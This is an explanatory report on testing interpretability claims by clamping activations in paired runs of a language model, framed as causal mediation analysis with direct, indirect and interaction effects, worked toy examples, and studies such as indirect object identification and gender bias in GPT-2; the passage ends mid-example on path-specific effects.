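# Mediation analysis of interpretability claims by clamping activations in paired runs

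## What clamping is and which claims it tests

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Its findings are usually claims about parts of the network, such as that one layer stores a fact, one attention head copies a name, or one direction represents refusal. To test such claims, researchers run a language model on a prompt, overwrite a chosen internal value, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how the answer changes. An *activation* is any number or vector the model computes while processing a prompt, and overwriting one is called *clamping*.

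The test is based on mediation analysis, a part of causal statistics. A pill may prevent strokes partly because it lowers blood pressure and partly for other reasons, and mediation analysis estimates how much of the benefit passes through blood pressure, the *mediator*. A doctor can't give a patient the pill and also hold blood pressure at exactly the value it would have had without the pill, but the equivalent in a language model takes only a few lines of code.

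### From prompt to answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector. These vectors are the starting state of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position that passes through the model's layers in order. Each layer contains two kinds of component that change the stream:

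- An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream.
- An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is.

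A normalisation step rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before it enters a head or an MLP. After the last layer, another step normalises the vector again, and a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next.

Each attention head adds its output to the stream. If x is the stream that enters an attention layer with twelve heads, the stream that leaves it is x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x). Every later component takes this sum as input, so a head in an early layer can affect the answer in two ways. Its output can stay in the stream until the final matrix uses it, or later heads and MLPs can use it and change what they add to the stream.

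This report uses one small task as its example throughout. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The task is called *indirect object identification* because Mary is the indirect object. John, whose name appears twice, is the subject. A rule that solves the task is to list the names so far, remove any that repeat, and output what remains. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads each. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 heads.

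The usual score for the task is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the correct name has the higher logit, and it doesn't change when both logits rise or fall equally. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the indirect object had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name over the other. The probability of the correct name averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names.

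### Three claims about one direction

Many interpretability claims concern a *direction*, a unit vector in activation space. The projection of an activation onto the direction is its *coordinate*, a single number. The claim that a direction "represents" which person is the indirect object could mean several things.

1. **Correlation.** The coordinate differs systematically between prompts where Mary is the indirect object and prompts where John is. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations, can then read the answer off the model's internal state.
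2. **Steering.** Pushing the coordinate up or down changes which name the model outputs.
3. **Mediation.** When the prompt changes, the coordinate changes with it, and the change in the coordinate is what moves the output.

A toy model is enough to distinguish these claims. Its stream contains three perpendicular directions, u, s and m, and its later layers compute the logit difference as 3 × (coordinate on s) + 2 × (coordinate on m). Nothing reads u. The clean prompt favours Mary, and the contrast prompt favours John.

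| Direction | Coordinate, clean run | Coordinate, contrast run | Clean run: effect of adding 2 | Clean run: effect of inserting the contrast value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |
| m | +1 | −1 | +4 | −4 |

The logit difference is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the contrast run, a gap of 4. A probe on u classifies the two prompts perfectly, but u has no effect on anything. Direction s has the strongest effect on the output of any direction in the model. Adding 2 to it during the contrast run would raise the logit difference from −2 to 4 and flip the answer to Mary. But neither prompt changes s, so s explains none of the gap. Only m carries the difference between the prompts to the output.

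Directions like u can exist in real models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that the neurons of an MLP influence the output only through one matrix, so any pattern of neuron activity which that matrix maps to zero has no effect on the output, however well it distinguishes the prompts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by exploiting noise even when the concept is absent. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that classifies statements as true or false and broke it into features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. The features that lined up best with the probe were poor guides to the model's behaviour. Features chosen partly by their activation levels flipped that behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times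 as often as the features that lined up best.

The case of s also has a real counterpart. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which are averages of selected head outputs over prompts that demonstrate a task. One model had to change verbs from present to past tense, and the other had to translate English into Spanish. Each model started from a prompt whose worked examples had been shuffled so that they no longer showed the task. The reference was the gain from copying in the last token's activations from the intact prompt at one layer and every layer after it. Adding the function vector at that first layer alone recovered 54% of the reference gain in one model and 82% in the other. Copying in the intact prompt's activation at the same single layer, which reproduces the natural change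 there, recovered under 2%. The function vector also recovered under 2% when it was scaled down to the size of the natural change. The vectors that worked had been 77 and 26 times that size.

Steering can still be useful evidence. Shih and colleagues chose the two settings because steering worked well there, and they intervened only at the last token, so the natural signal may be at other positions. They also report an edit that did change a value the model computes with. They fine-tuned a model to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move, then altered the stored state without changing the written text. The model applied its next move to the altered state on 80% of items in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Interpreting this result depended on knowing what the next step should be.

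Researchers often confuse the three claims. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They attribute this largely to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are wrong. For example, a reader can take "encodes" to mean any of the three claims.

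### What value to clamp to

A clamp needs a replacement value, and the choice decides which question the experiment answers.

The simplest clamp sets an attention head's output to zero, and the researcher checks whether the model can still do the task. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing and suspected this was one reason.

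Clamping to a *dataset mean* removes only what varies across the chosen prompts, so it keeps the offset and anything else the prompts share. Every indirect-object sentence repeats a name, for example, so an average over such sentences would still encode that repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, one sentence template at a time, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

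Clamping a coordinate to a chosen constant, such as +5, tests steering. Varying the constant can show how the output responds over a range of values, including values that no prompt would produce.

The last option is to clamp the activation to the value it took in a *paired run*, a run of the model on a matched prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Its activations reflect many facts, including that the text is English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence is about a location. Zeroing an activation may spoil the answer by destroying information about any of these. Values from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, whereas values from an Italian translation change the language. Of the four kinds of clamp, this one fits a mediation claim, because such a claim is about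 a particular difference between inputs.

### How the runs work

With the indirect-object sentence as the *clean prompt* and a matched sentence as the *contrast prompt*, the procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt. Record the logit difference and store the activations of interest.
2. Do the same with the contrast prompt.
3. Run one of the two prompts again. When the computation reaches the chosen activation, overwrite it with the stored value from the other prompt, and let the model compute everything after that point afresh.

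*Denoising* puts a clean value into the contrast run to see what restores the answer, while *noising* puts a contrast value into the clean run to see what breaks it. In both, the model recomputes everything that depends on the overwritten value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines this formally. Components earlier in the order compute their values as usual, the chosen component takes the value a instead of its own, and any component that reads it receives a, and so on up to the output. The recomputation has to include the keys and values, which are the vectors attention heads use to look up earlier positions. Software often stores these to save time, and if it reused a stale copy, later layers would still read the unclamped state.

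A clamp can also hold a component still while something else changes. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and changed its answer from 17 to 15 by raising the activation of one neuron. They then found two ways of overwriting attention outputs that restored the answer 17. The two replacements made similar immediate contributions to the output, but their final effects on the log-odds between the digits 7 and 5 differed by 0.119. When Huang and Liu clamped the outputs of the later MLPs to their values from the run with the raised neuron and neither replacement, the difference fell to 0.0025, which shows that the later MLPs had produced nearly all of it.

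Before any of this, one should check that clamping an activation to the value it already has leaves the output exactly unchanged. If the output changes, the code has altered something besides the intended activation, perhaps by rounding the stored numbers or by writing a value from one token position into another. In *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), which transplants internal states between a base model and its further-trained descendant, runs with such clamps matched the ordinary logits exactly in every retained record. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) likewise confirms that its clamps reproduce the baseline when there is no other edit. However, code that never overwrites anything also passes this check. A complementary test is to replace the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, with the stream from a contrast prompt of equal length. The output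 must then equal the contrast run's output, since the later layers have no other input.

### One operation, several names

Papers call clamping to a paired run *activation patching*, *interchange intervention*, *causal tracing*, *resample ablation* or *causal mediation analysis*. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the first two as synonyms, but notes that some authors also use "activation patching" for zeroing and for edits closer to steering. "Causal tracing" is the most ambiguous name. It originally referred to a method that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, but later writers applied it to denoising in general, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it. Papers also still differ on "causal mediation analysis". *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) equates it with activation patching, whereas *PatchLens* (2026),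 a tool for non-experts, presents patching as an application of it. The second description is more exact, because patching is something one does to a model, while mediation analysis is a way to define what the result measures.

### Two contrast prompts for Mary and John

Patching can only find components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of contrast prompt determines what the experiment tests. Two contrast prompts are commonly used for the indirect-object task.

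The first contrast prompt swaps the roles of the two names: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, build their pairs this way and favour it because the contrast prompt is an ordinary example of the task. Both sentences contain a repeated name, so a component that detects only that some name repeats will activate the same way in both runs, and patching will miss it even if the model depends on it. The swap also moves the indirect object from the first name to the second. Exchanging the names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") changes the indirect object but keeps it in first position.

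The other contrast uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and neither Mary nor John appears. This contrast reveals components that detect repetition as well as those that carry a particular name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for identifying what a single component tracks, and broad ones for confirming that a proposed set of components is complete.

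The choice also changes the size of the effect. The role-swapped sentence is an equally typical example of the task, so its logit difference (Mary minus John) should average about −3.56, making the gap between the two runs about 7.1. With three unrelated names, the model should show little preference between Mary and John, so the contrast score should be near zero and the gap near 3.6. A head that accounts for 2 points of logit difference would therefore carry 28% of the gap with the role-swapped sentence and 56% with the unrelated names. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect patching assigns to a component depends partly on the state of the components around it, so the share can shift even within one pair of prompts.

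## Direct, indirect and interaction effects defined by four runs

Even for a fixed pair of prompts, noising and denoising can give very different shares for the same component because they measure different quantities. Four runs of the model are enough to define both quantities and the difference between them.

Let Y(input, mediator value) be the outcome, such as the logit difference, when the model runs on an input with the mediator clamped to a given value. Let M(clean) and M(contrast) be the values the mediator takes on the two prompts without clamping. The *bypass* is every route from input to output that doesn't pass through the mediator. For one attention head in GPT-2 small, these routes include the other heads in its layer and the residual stream that runs past them.

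Crossing the two inputs with the two mediator values gives four runs:

| Run | Input | Mediator value | Outcome | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | contrast | M(contrast) | Y(contrast, M(contrast)) | Y₀₀ |
| Denoising | contrast | M(clean) | Y(contrast, M(clean)) | Y₀₁ |
| Noising | clean | M(contrast) | Y(clean, M(contrast)) | Y₁₀ |
| Clean | clean | M(clean) | Y(clean, M(clean)) | Y₁₁ |

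In the short form, the first digit stands for the input and the second for the mediator, with 1 for clean and 0 for contrast. The clean and contrast runs need no clamp, because clamping a mediator to the value it already has changes nothing.

### A toy model with an interaction

Suppose a model computes its score as Y = 2m + b + 3mb, where m is the mediator and b is whatever the bypass carries. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. The four scores are then Y₀₀ = 0, Y₀₁ = 2, Y₁₀ = 1 and Y₁₁ = 6. Every effect is a difference between these scores:

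| Effect | Formula | Toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ | 6 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ | 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ | 5 |
| Pure direct effect | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | 1 |
| Total direct effect | Y₁₁ − Y₀₁ | 4 |
| Interaction | Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀ | 3 |

One measures an indirect effect by changing the mediator with the input fixed, and a direct effect by changing the input with the mediator fixed. Either effect is *pure* if the fixed variable has its contrast value, and *total* if it has its clean value. A direct effect avoids the mediator but may still pass through dozens of other components.

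The *interaction* is the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect. It is also the total direct effect minus the pure direct effect, since both subtractions give the same four terms. The total effect is the sum of the two pure effects and the interaction:

pure indirect + pure direct + interaction = (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀)

= Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = total effect.

The proof uses nothing but addition and subtraction, so it holds for any model and any numerical outcome, however nonlinear the model is.

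In the toy model, the interaction comes from the product term, 3mb, which contributes only when m and b are both 1. Denoising sets m to 1 while b is still 0, so it recovers the 2 points from 2m but none of the 3 from the product, which gives a mediated share of 2/6, or 33%. Noising sets m to 0 while b is still 1, so it removes both terms, a total of 5 points, and gives a mediated share of 5/6, or 83%.

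Both percentages are correct, and neither is more truly the mediator's share, because the 3 points depend on the mediator and the bypass together. A researcher who noised the mediator and the bypass in separate experiments would attribute 5 points to the mediator and 4 to the bypass, which add up to 150% of the total effect. Denoising each separately would give 2 and 1, or 50%. The shares add up to 100% only when one effect is total and the other pure (5 + 1 or 2 + 4).

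The two shares can be as far apart as 0% and 100%. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* in which a drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone. Both pure effects are therefore zero and the whole benefit is interaction, so denoising the proteins would recover 0% of the benefit and noising them would remove 100%. Interaction can also be negative. If either the mediator or the bypass is enough to produce the answer, as in Y = m + b − mb, denoising the mediator recovers 100% of the effect and noising it removes 0%.

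Shares are also hard to interpret when effects oppose each other, and the separate effects are then more informative. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. Pregnancy also raises the risk of thrombosis, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so its indirect effect is protective. If the direct effect were +3, the indirect effect −2 and the interaction zero, the total effect would be 1 and the mediated share −200%.

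### Holding the mediator at a constant

A researcher can also hold the mediator at one constant, m, in both runs while the input changes. The difference between those runs is the *controlled direct effect*:

CDE(m) = Y(clean, m) − Y(contrast, m).

In the toy model, the controlled direct effect is 1 + 3m, where m is the constant to which the mediator is clamped. It is 1 when m = 0, 2.5 when m = 0.5, and 7 when m = 2, which is more than the total effect. Without the product term, it would be 1 for every m. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, note that the older literature on direct effects dealt with linear models, in which the controlled and pure direct effects are equal, so there was no need to choose between them.

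*Natural* effects use the value the mediator takes on one of the two inputs. For a single pair of prompts, the controlled direct effect at m = M(contrast) equals the pure direct effect. Across many pairs the two can differ, because activation patching gives each pair its own mediator value, while a controlled effect uses the same constant for every pair.

Pearl explains the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin and a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on the drug. If he starts the drug but still takes no aspirin, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If he takes the same dose of aspirin with or without the drug, the drug helps, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is positive. A doctor who could prescribe a fixed dose of aspirin to everyone would want to know the controlled effect.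 If the drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin to treat them, a manufacturer planning to remove this side effect would want to know the natural effect, because patients would then take only as much aspirin as they do without the drug.

In a language model, the pure direct effect is the prompt's effect when one component doesn't respond to the change of prompt. A constant clamp measures the prompt's effect with the component fixed at a chosen value, which can't establish mediation. Suppose the toy model's mediator is 1 on both prompts and so carries no information about which prompt the model received. The total effect is then 6 − 2 = 4. Clamping the mediator to 0 in both runs shrinks the effect to 1, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the mediator carried the missing 3 points. Activation patching correctly gives an indirect effect of zero because it inserts the value the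 mediator already had.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Clamping the mediator to a constant blocks the path through it, but, as Pearl points out, holding variables constant can't block the direct path and leave the indirect one open. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make a related point about clamping to a dataset mean, as Wang and colleagues do for the indirect-object task. The mean is not the activation either prompt produces, so these clamps define neither a pure indirect effect nor an interaction.

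### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

These definitions come from epidemiology. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, the statistician James Robins was already studying controlled direct effects in 1986. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland addressed how to separate an exposure's direct effects from those relayed through an intermediate variable, and introduced the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect.

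Richardson and Rotnitzky illustrate the pure direct effect with a trial in which some smokers quit, which lowers their risk of both hypertension and heart attack. The pure direct effect is the part of the protection against heart attack that bypasses hypertension. It is the change in heart attacks if people quit but each person's hypertension stayed as it would have been had they kept smoking. The total indirect effect is the further change when hypertension also responds to quitting. The two add up to the total effect because only the total indirect effect includes the interaction between quitting and hypertension. Measuring them in people requires strong assumptions.

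Pearl adopted the pure direct effect in 2001 and renamed it the *natural* direct effect. He also defined the natural indirect effect as the change in the outcome when the input stays at its reference value but the mediator takes the value it would have if the input changed. This is the pure indirect effect, so the two natural effects add up to the total effect only when the interaction is zero, as in a linear model. His general formula for the total effect subtracts the natural direct effect of the reverse change of input from the natural indirect effect. In the toy model, going back from the clean to the contrast input with the mediator held at its clean value changes the score by 2 − 6 = −4. The natural indirect effect is 2, so the formula gives a total effect of 2 − (−4) = 6.

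Tyler VanderWeele, another epidemiologist, later split the total effect into four parts, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out:

total effect = CDE(m) + reference interaction + mediated interaction + pure indirect effect.

The mediated interaction is the interaction defined above. The reference interaction is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect, so it depends on the chosen constant. With m = 0.5, the four parts in the toy model sum to 2.5 − 1.5 + 3 + 2 = 6. If the constant equals M(contrast), the reference interaction is zero and the four parts reduce to three. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, commonly treated as a statistical nuisance, can be informative in its own right.

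VanderWeele also uses "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Other epidemiologists do the same, for example in *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke*. Vaidvanathan and colleagues brought this usage to activation patching, arguing that noising is the more common experiment. In the toy model, the "natural indirect effect" is 2 in Pearl's sense and 5 in VanderWeele's. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity with the names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect", though "pure" and "total" are enough without "natural".

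Even these terms depend on which prompt is the reference, which so far has been the contrast prompt. If the clean prompt were the reference, the pure indirect effect would be the change from inserting the contrast mediator into the clean run, which is −5 in the toy model. This is the same noising experiment as before, but its effect is now called "pure" and has the opposite sign. The interaction is still 3, because swapping the two prompts doesn't change its formula. To interpret a published value, a reader needs to know which two runs the researchers subtracted.

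### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, made an early attempt to measure natural direct and indirect effects inside language models. They studied gender bias with prompts such as "The nurse said that". One version of GPT-2 gave the next word "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1.

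Their outcome y was this ratio: the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. They expressed each effect as a proportional change from the nurse prompt, which served as the reference:

- total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1
- natural direct effect = y(man, mediator from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1
- natural indirect effect = y(nurse, mediator from man) / y(nurse) − 1

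For the example prompt, the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. Both natural effects follow Pearl's definitions and are pure. Vig and colleagues averaged each effect over their prompts.

One set of experiments used neurons at the position of the profession word as mediators. It covered 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, and always replaced the profession with a gendered word that went against the stereotype, such as "doctor" with "woman". The other set used attention heads as mediators and clamped their attention weights instead of their outputs. Its prompts required the model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Here "was caring" was the stereotypical continuation and "was screaming" was the alternative. The changed input replaced "she" with "he".

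Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to about 1.6 billion parameters, and repeated some experiments on five other kinds of model. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect on the profession prompts was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. On the pronoun prompts from Winobias, a set of sentences that test for gender bias, the effect rose from 0.25 in GPT-2 small to 1.05 in the largest model.

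Clamping a small fraction of the components reproduced the indirect effect of clamping all of them. On Winobias, clamping 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as large an effect as clamping every head, and most of the important heads were in the middle layers. On the profession prompts, clamping 4% of the neurons was enough. Vig and colleagues found that many of the remaining components reduced the effect, so a well-chosen group can match the whole set partly because it leaves them out.

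They also found that the total effect was roughly the sum of the natural direct and natural indirect effects when the mediators were heads. If both effects are pure, the sum holds only when the interaction is near zero, which they called surprising in such a nonlinear model. They then compared the total indirect effect with the pure indirect effect for each head and each Winobias example. A straight line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two were about equal on average. The line accounted for 78% of the variance, so individual cases agreed less closely. Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the small interaction to the prompts, which differ only in one pronoun, and measured much larger interactions with prompts that differ more.

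For neurons, by contrast, the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 small summed to 4.0, but clamping all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons act synergistically. Some of the gap between the two figures could arise because the effect is measured as a proportional change in the ratio y. Suppose each of ten neurons doubles y, regardless of the others. Each has an effect of 1, so the separate effects sum to 10, but clamping all ten multiplies y by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, an effect of 1,023.

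### Why the log-odds scale gives exact sums

Taking logarithms removes this problem, because effects that multiply the odds add to the log-odds. Each of the ten neurons then contributes log 2, and together they contribute exactly ten times as much. The same change of scale can remove an interaction between a mediator and its bypass. Suppose the odds of one answer over another are 1 in the contrast run, 2 in the denoising run, 3 in the noising run and 6 in the clean run:

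| Scale | Total effect | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect | Interaction | Share by denoising | Share by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 39% | 39% |

The mediator doubles the odds whatever the bypass carries, so on the log scale its effect doesn't depend on the bypass. If it doubled the odds in one case and tripled them in the other, there would be an interaction on both scales. A claim about interaction therefore always refers to a particular outcome measure. The logit difference is on the log-odds scale because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Mary" to the probability of "John".

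Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, built their definitions on this scale. A verb phrase is *distributive* if it applies to each member of a group separately. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies "Mia laughed". But "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" is ambiguous, since they may have pushed it only together, and so it doesn't guarantee "Mia pushed a rock". The models had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The outcome y was the odds that a model answers "no", and the change of input replaced a distributive phrase with an ambiguous one. Ban and colleagues defined:

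- total effect = log [ y(ambiguous) / y(distributive) ]
- natural indirect effect = log [ y(ambiguous) / y(ambiguous, mediator from distributive) ]
- natural direct effect = log [ y(ambiguous, mediator from distributive) / y(distributive) ]

Adding the last two gives exactly the total effect, because the middle run appears once as a denominator and once as a numerator and so cancels.

The logarithm turns ratios of odds into differences, but the sum is exact because of the choice of runs. With the distributive sentence as the reference, the natural indirect effect is a total indirect effect and the natural direct effect is a pure direct effect, and these two add up to the total effect on any difference scale. Ban and colleagues acknowledge that their natural indirect effect differs from that of Vig and colleagues, which is pure. An exact sum doesn't rule out an interaction, because the total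 indirect effect includes it.

Five of the six models answered "yes" to every item, distributive or ambiguous, and the sixth did so with very few exceptions. But in five of the six, an ambiguous phrase raised the log-odds of "no" by a statistically significant amount. The average effect was largest in DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, at 0.86, which multiplies the odds of "no" by about 2.4. One neuron in that model had an average natural indirect effect of 0.67, or 79% of the total effect. Because this is a total indirect effect, the 79% includes any interaction between the neuron and the rest of the model. Measuring how much of the effect the neuron can produce alone would require inserting its value from the ambiguous sentence into the run on the distributive one.

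## What mediation analysis requires and what a transformer supplies

Researchers studying people can observe only two of the four runs that define these effects, because each person's mediator takes the value that goes with the treatment they received. They have to rely on assumptions to infer the other two, which combine one treatment with the mediator value from the other. In a neural network, they can run these mixed cases directly by clamping activations, so most of the assumptions are unnecessary. They still have to choose the right mediator, prompts and outcome measure.

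### What human studies assume

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses the example of a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops were meant to reduce depression, partly by helping people find work. Because the trial assigned people at random, nothing else should systematically affect both who attended and either who found work or who was depressed. But the trial didn't randomize who found work. Good health could both help someone get a job and improve their mood, and a researcher who ignored health would then attribute its effect to the job. The researcher has to measure every such common cause, or *confounder*, and adjust for it.

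Two further conditions get less attention. *Positivity* requires that every relevant combination of treatment and mediator occurs among comparable people. *Consistency* requires that a mediator value has the same effect whether it arose by itself or someone set it.

The most contested assumption is *cross-world independence*. In the notation of the previous section, it states that Y(a, m) is statistically independent of M(a′), where a and a′ are different treatments. Among comparable people, then, the mediator value someone would have without the treatment must carry no information about how they would respond to the treatment at any given mediator value. With this assumption and the absence of confounding, a researcher can calculate the missing average from two quantities that are observable:

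average of Y(a, M(a′)) = sum over m of [average Y given a and m] × [probability of m given a′].

*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) describes how the assumption could fail on its own. In its hypothetical example, a genetic marker slows walking in people with natural knees. Knee replacement removes that effect, but carriers scar badly after surgery, which lowers their quality of life. Because the marker affects walking speed only without surgery and quality of life only with it, it is not an ordinary confounder in either group.

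An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose half of all patients carry the marker, and without surgery only the non-carriers walk at normal speed. After surgery, half of each group walks at normal speed. A patient who has had surgery has a good quality of life only if they walk at normal speed and lack the marker. If everyone had the surgery but kept the walking speed they would have had without it, 50% would have a good quality of life, because the non-carriers meet both conditions. The formula gives 25%, because it multiplies the share of surgical patients with normal speed who have a good quality of life (half) by the share of patients without surgery who have normal speed (also half). Andrews and Didelez also give bounds that don't assume cross-world independence, which in this example run from 0% to 50%.

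The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure cross-world independence. According to Andrews and Didelez, Robins and Greenland thought that checking it would take a "crossover trial without carryover effects". In such a trial, researchers would observe a person under one condition, return everything to its earlier state, and observe the same person under the other condition.

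### Running the missing combination

Researchers can repeat that trial on a language model any number of times, because its weights don't change between runs and the same prompt produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. They can therefore observe the outcome of the noising run, which combines the clean input with the contrast mediator, instead of estimating it.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how a transformer maps onto a causal model. The input corresponds to the background variables, the activations and output are the variables that depend on them, and a clamp is an intervention exactly as causal theory defines it. Any random numbers the network uses count as further inputs, which the researcher can record and reuse.

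There is no confounding, because the researcher chooses the prompt and sets the mediator, so no hidden cause can influence either. Setting the mediator also satisfies positivity, which passive observation would violate because a given prompt always produces the same mediator value. Cross-world independence may well be false for a language model, since a prompt's wording could affect both the mediator's value in the contrast run and the clean run's sensitivity to that value. This does no harm, because the researcher measures the clean run with the contrast run's mediator value separately for each pair of prompts and then averages the results. In the knee example, the same procedure would have given 50%.

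Some work on neural networks still invokes the assumption, sometimes incorrectly. *CausalPrune* (2026), a method for discarding tokens in vision-language models, uses it to justify writing the total effect as the sum of two pure effects. But that sum requires zero interaction, which the assumption doesn't guarantee. In the previous section's toy model, every value is fixed, so independence holds trivially, yet the pure effects add up to 3 and the total effect is 6. Mechanistic Validity's *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, the documentation of a set of interpretability tools, gives the same sum for transformer components.

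### The recanting witness

A mediator's indirect effect includes every route through it. Many interpretability claims are narrower, for example that an early head affects the answer through one particular later head. Statisticians call the effect along chosen routes a *path-specific effect*. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives the conditions under which experiments can determine one.

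Avin and colleagues use the example of the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it would need its with-AZT value on the direct route and its without-AZT value on the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, by analogy with a witness who changes their testimony. The same question about painkillers doesn't raise this problem, because headaches in this example affect survival only through painkillers.

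Avin and colleagues constructed two models to prove that experiments can't determine the effect when there is a recanting witness. We can picture each model as a population with three equally common types of person. The table gives the witness's value without and with the treatment.

| Type of person | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| B | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| C | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

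In both populations, the witness is 1 in two-thirds of untreated people and one-third of treated people. But the treatment changes the witness in everyone in the first population and only in type B in the second. Suppose the outcome occurs if the witness is 1 on either of two routes, and otherwise depends on a coin toss. When one route carries the treated value and the other the untreated value, the outcome occurs in 100% of the first population and 83% of the second. Every experiment gives the same result in both populations, so none can determine the path-specific effect.

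Researchers who study mediation in humans still work around this result. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) examines alternative effects for cases where the original ones cannot be identified because of a recanting witness.

The residual stream creates recanting witnesses at every layer. When a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 small adds its output to the stream, 84 later heads, eight MLPs and the final matrix can all take it as input. If a claim concerns the route through just one of those later heads, the early head's output is a recanting witness because it lies on both that route and the routes that bypass the later head.

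A small example shows how clamps can help. An early head writes h, another component writes k, and a later head reads both and writes g = 2h + k. The logit difference is h + g. Both h and k are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, so the clean score is 4. The early head contributes 2 of these points through the later head.
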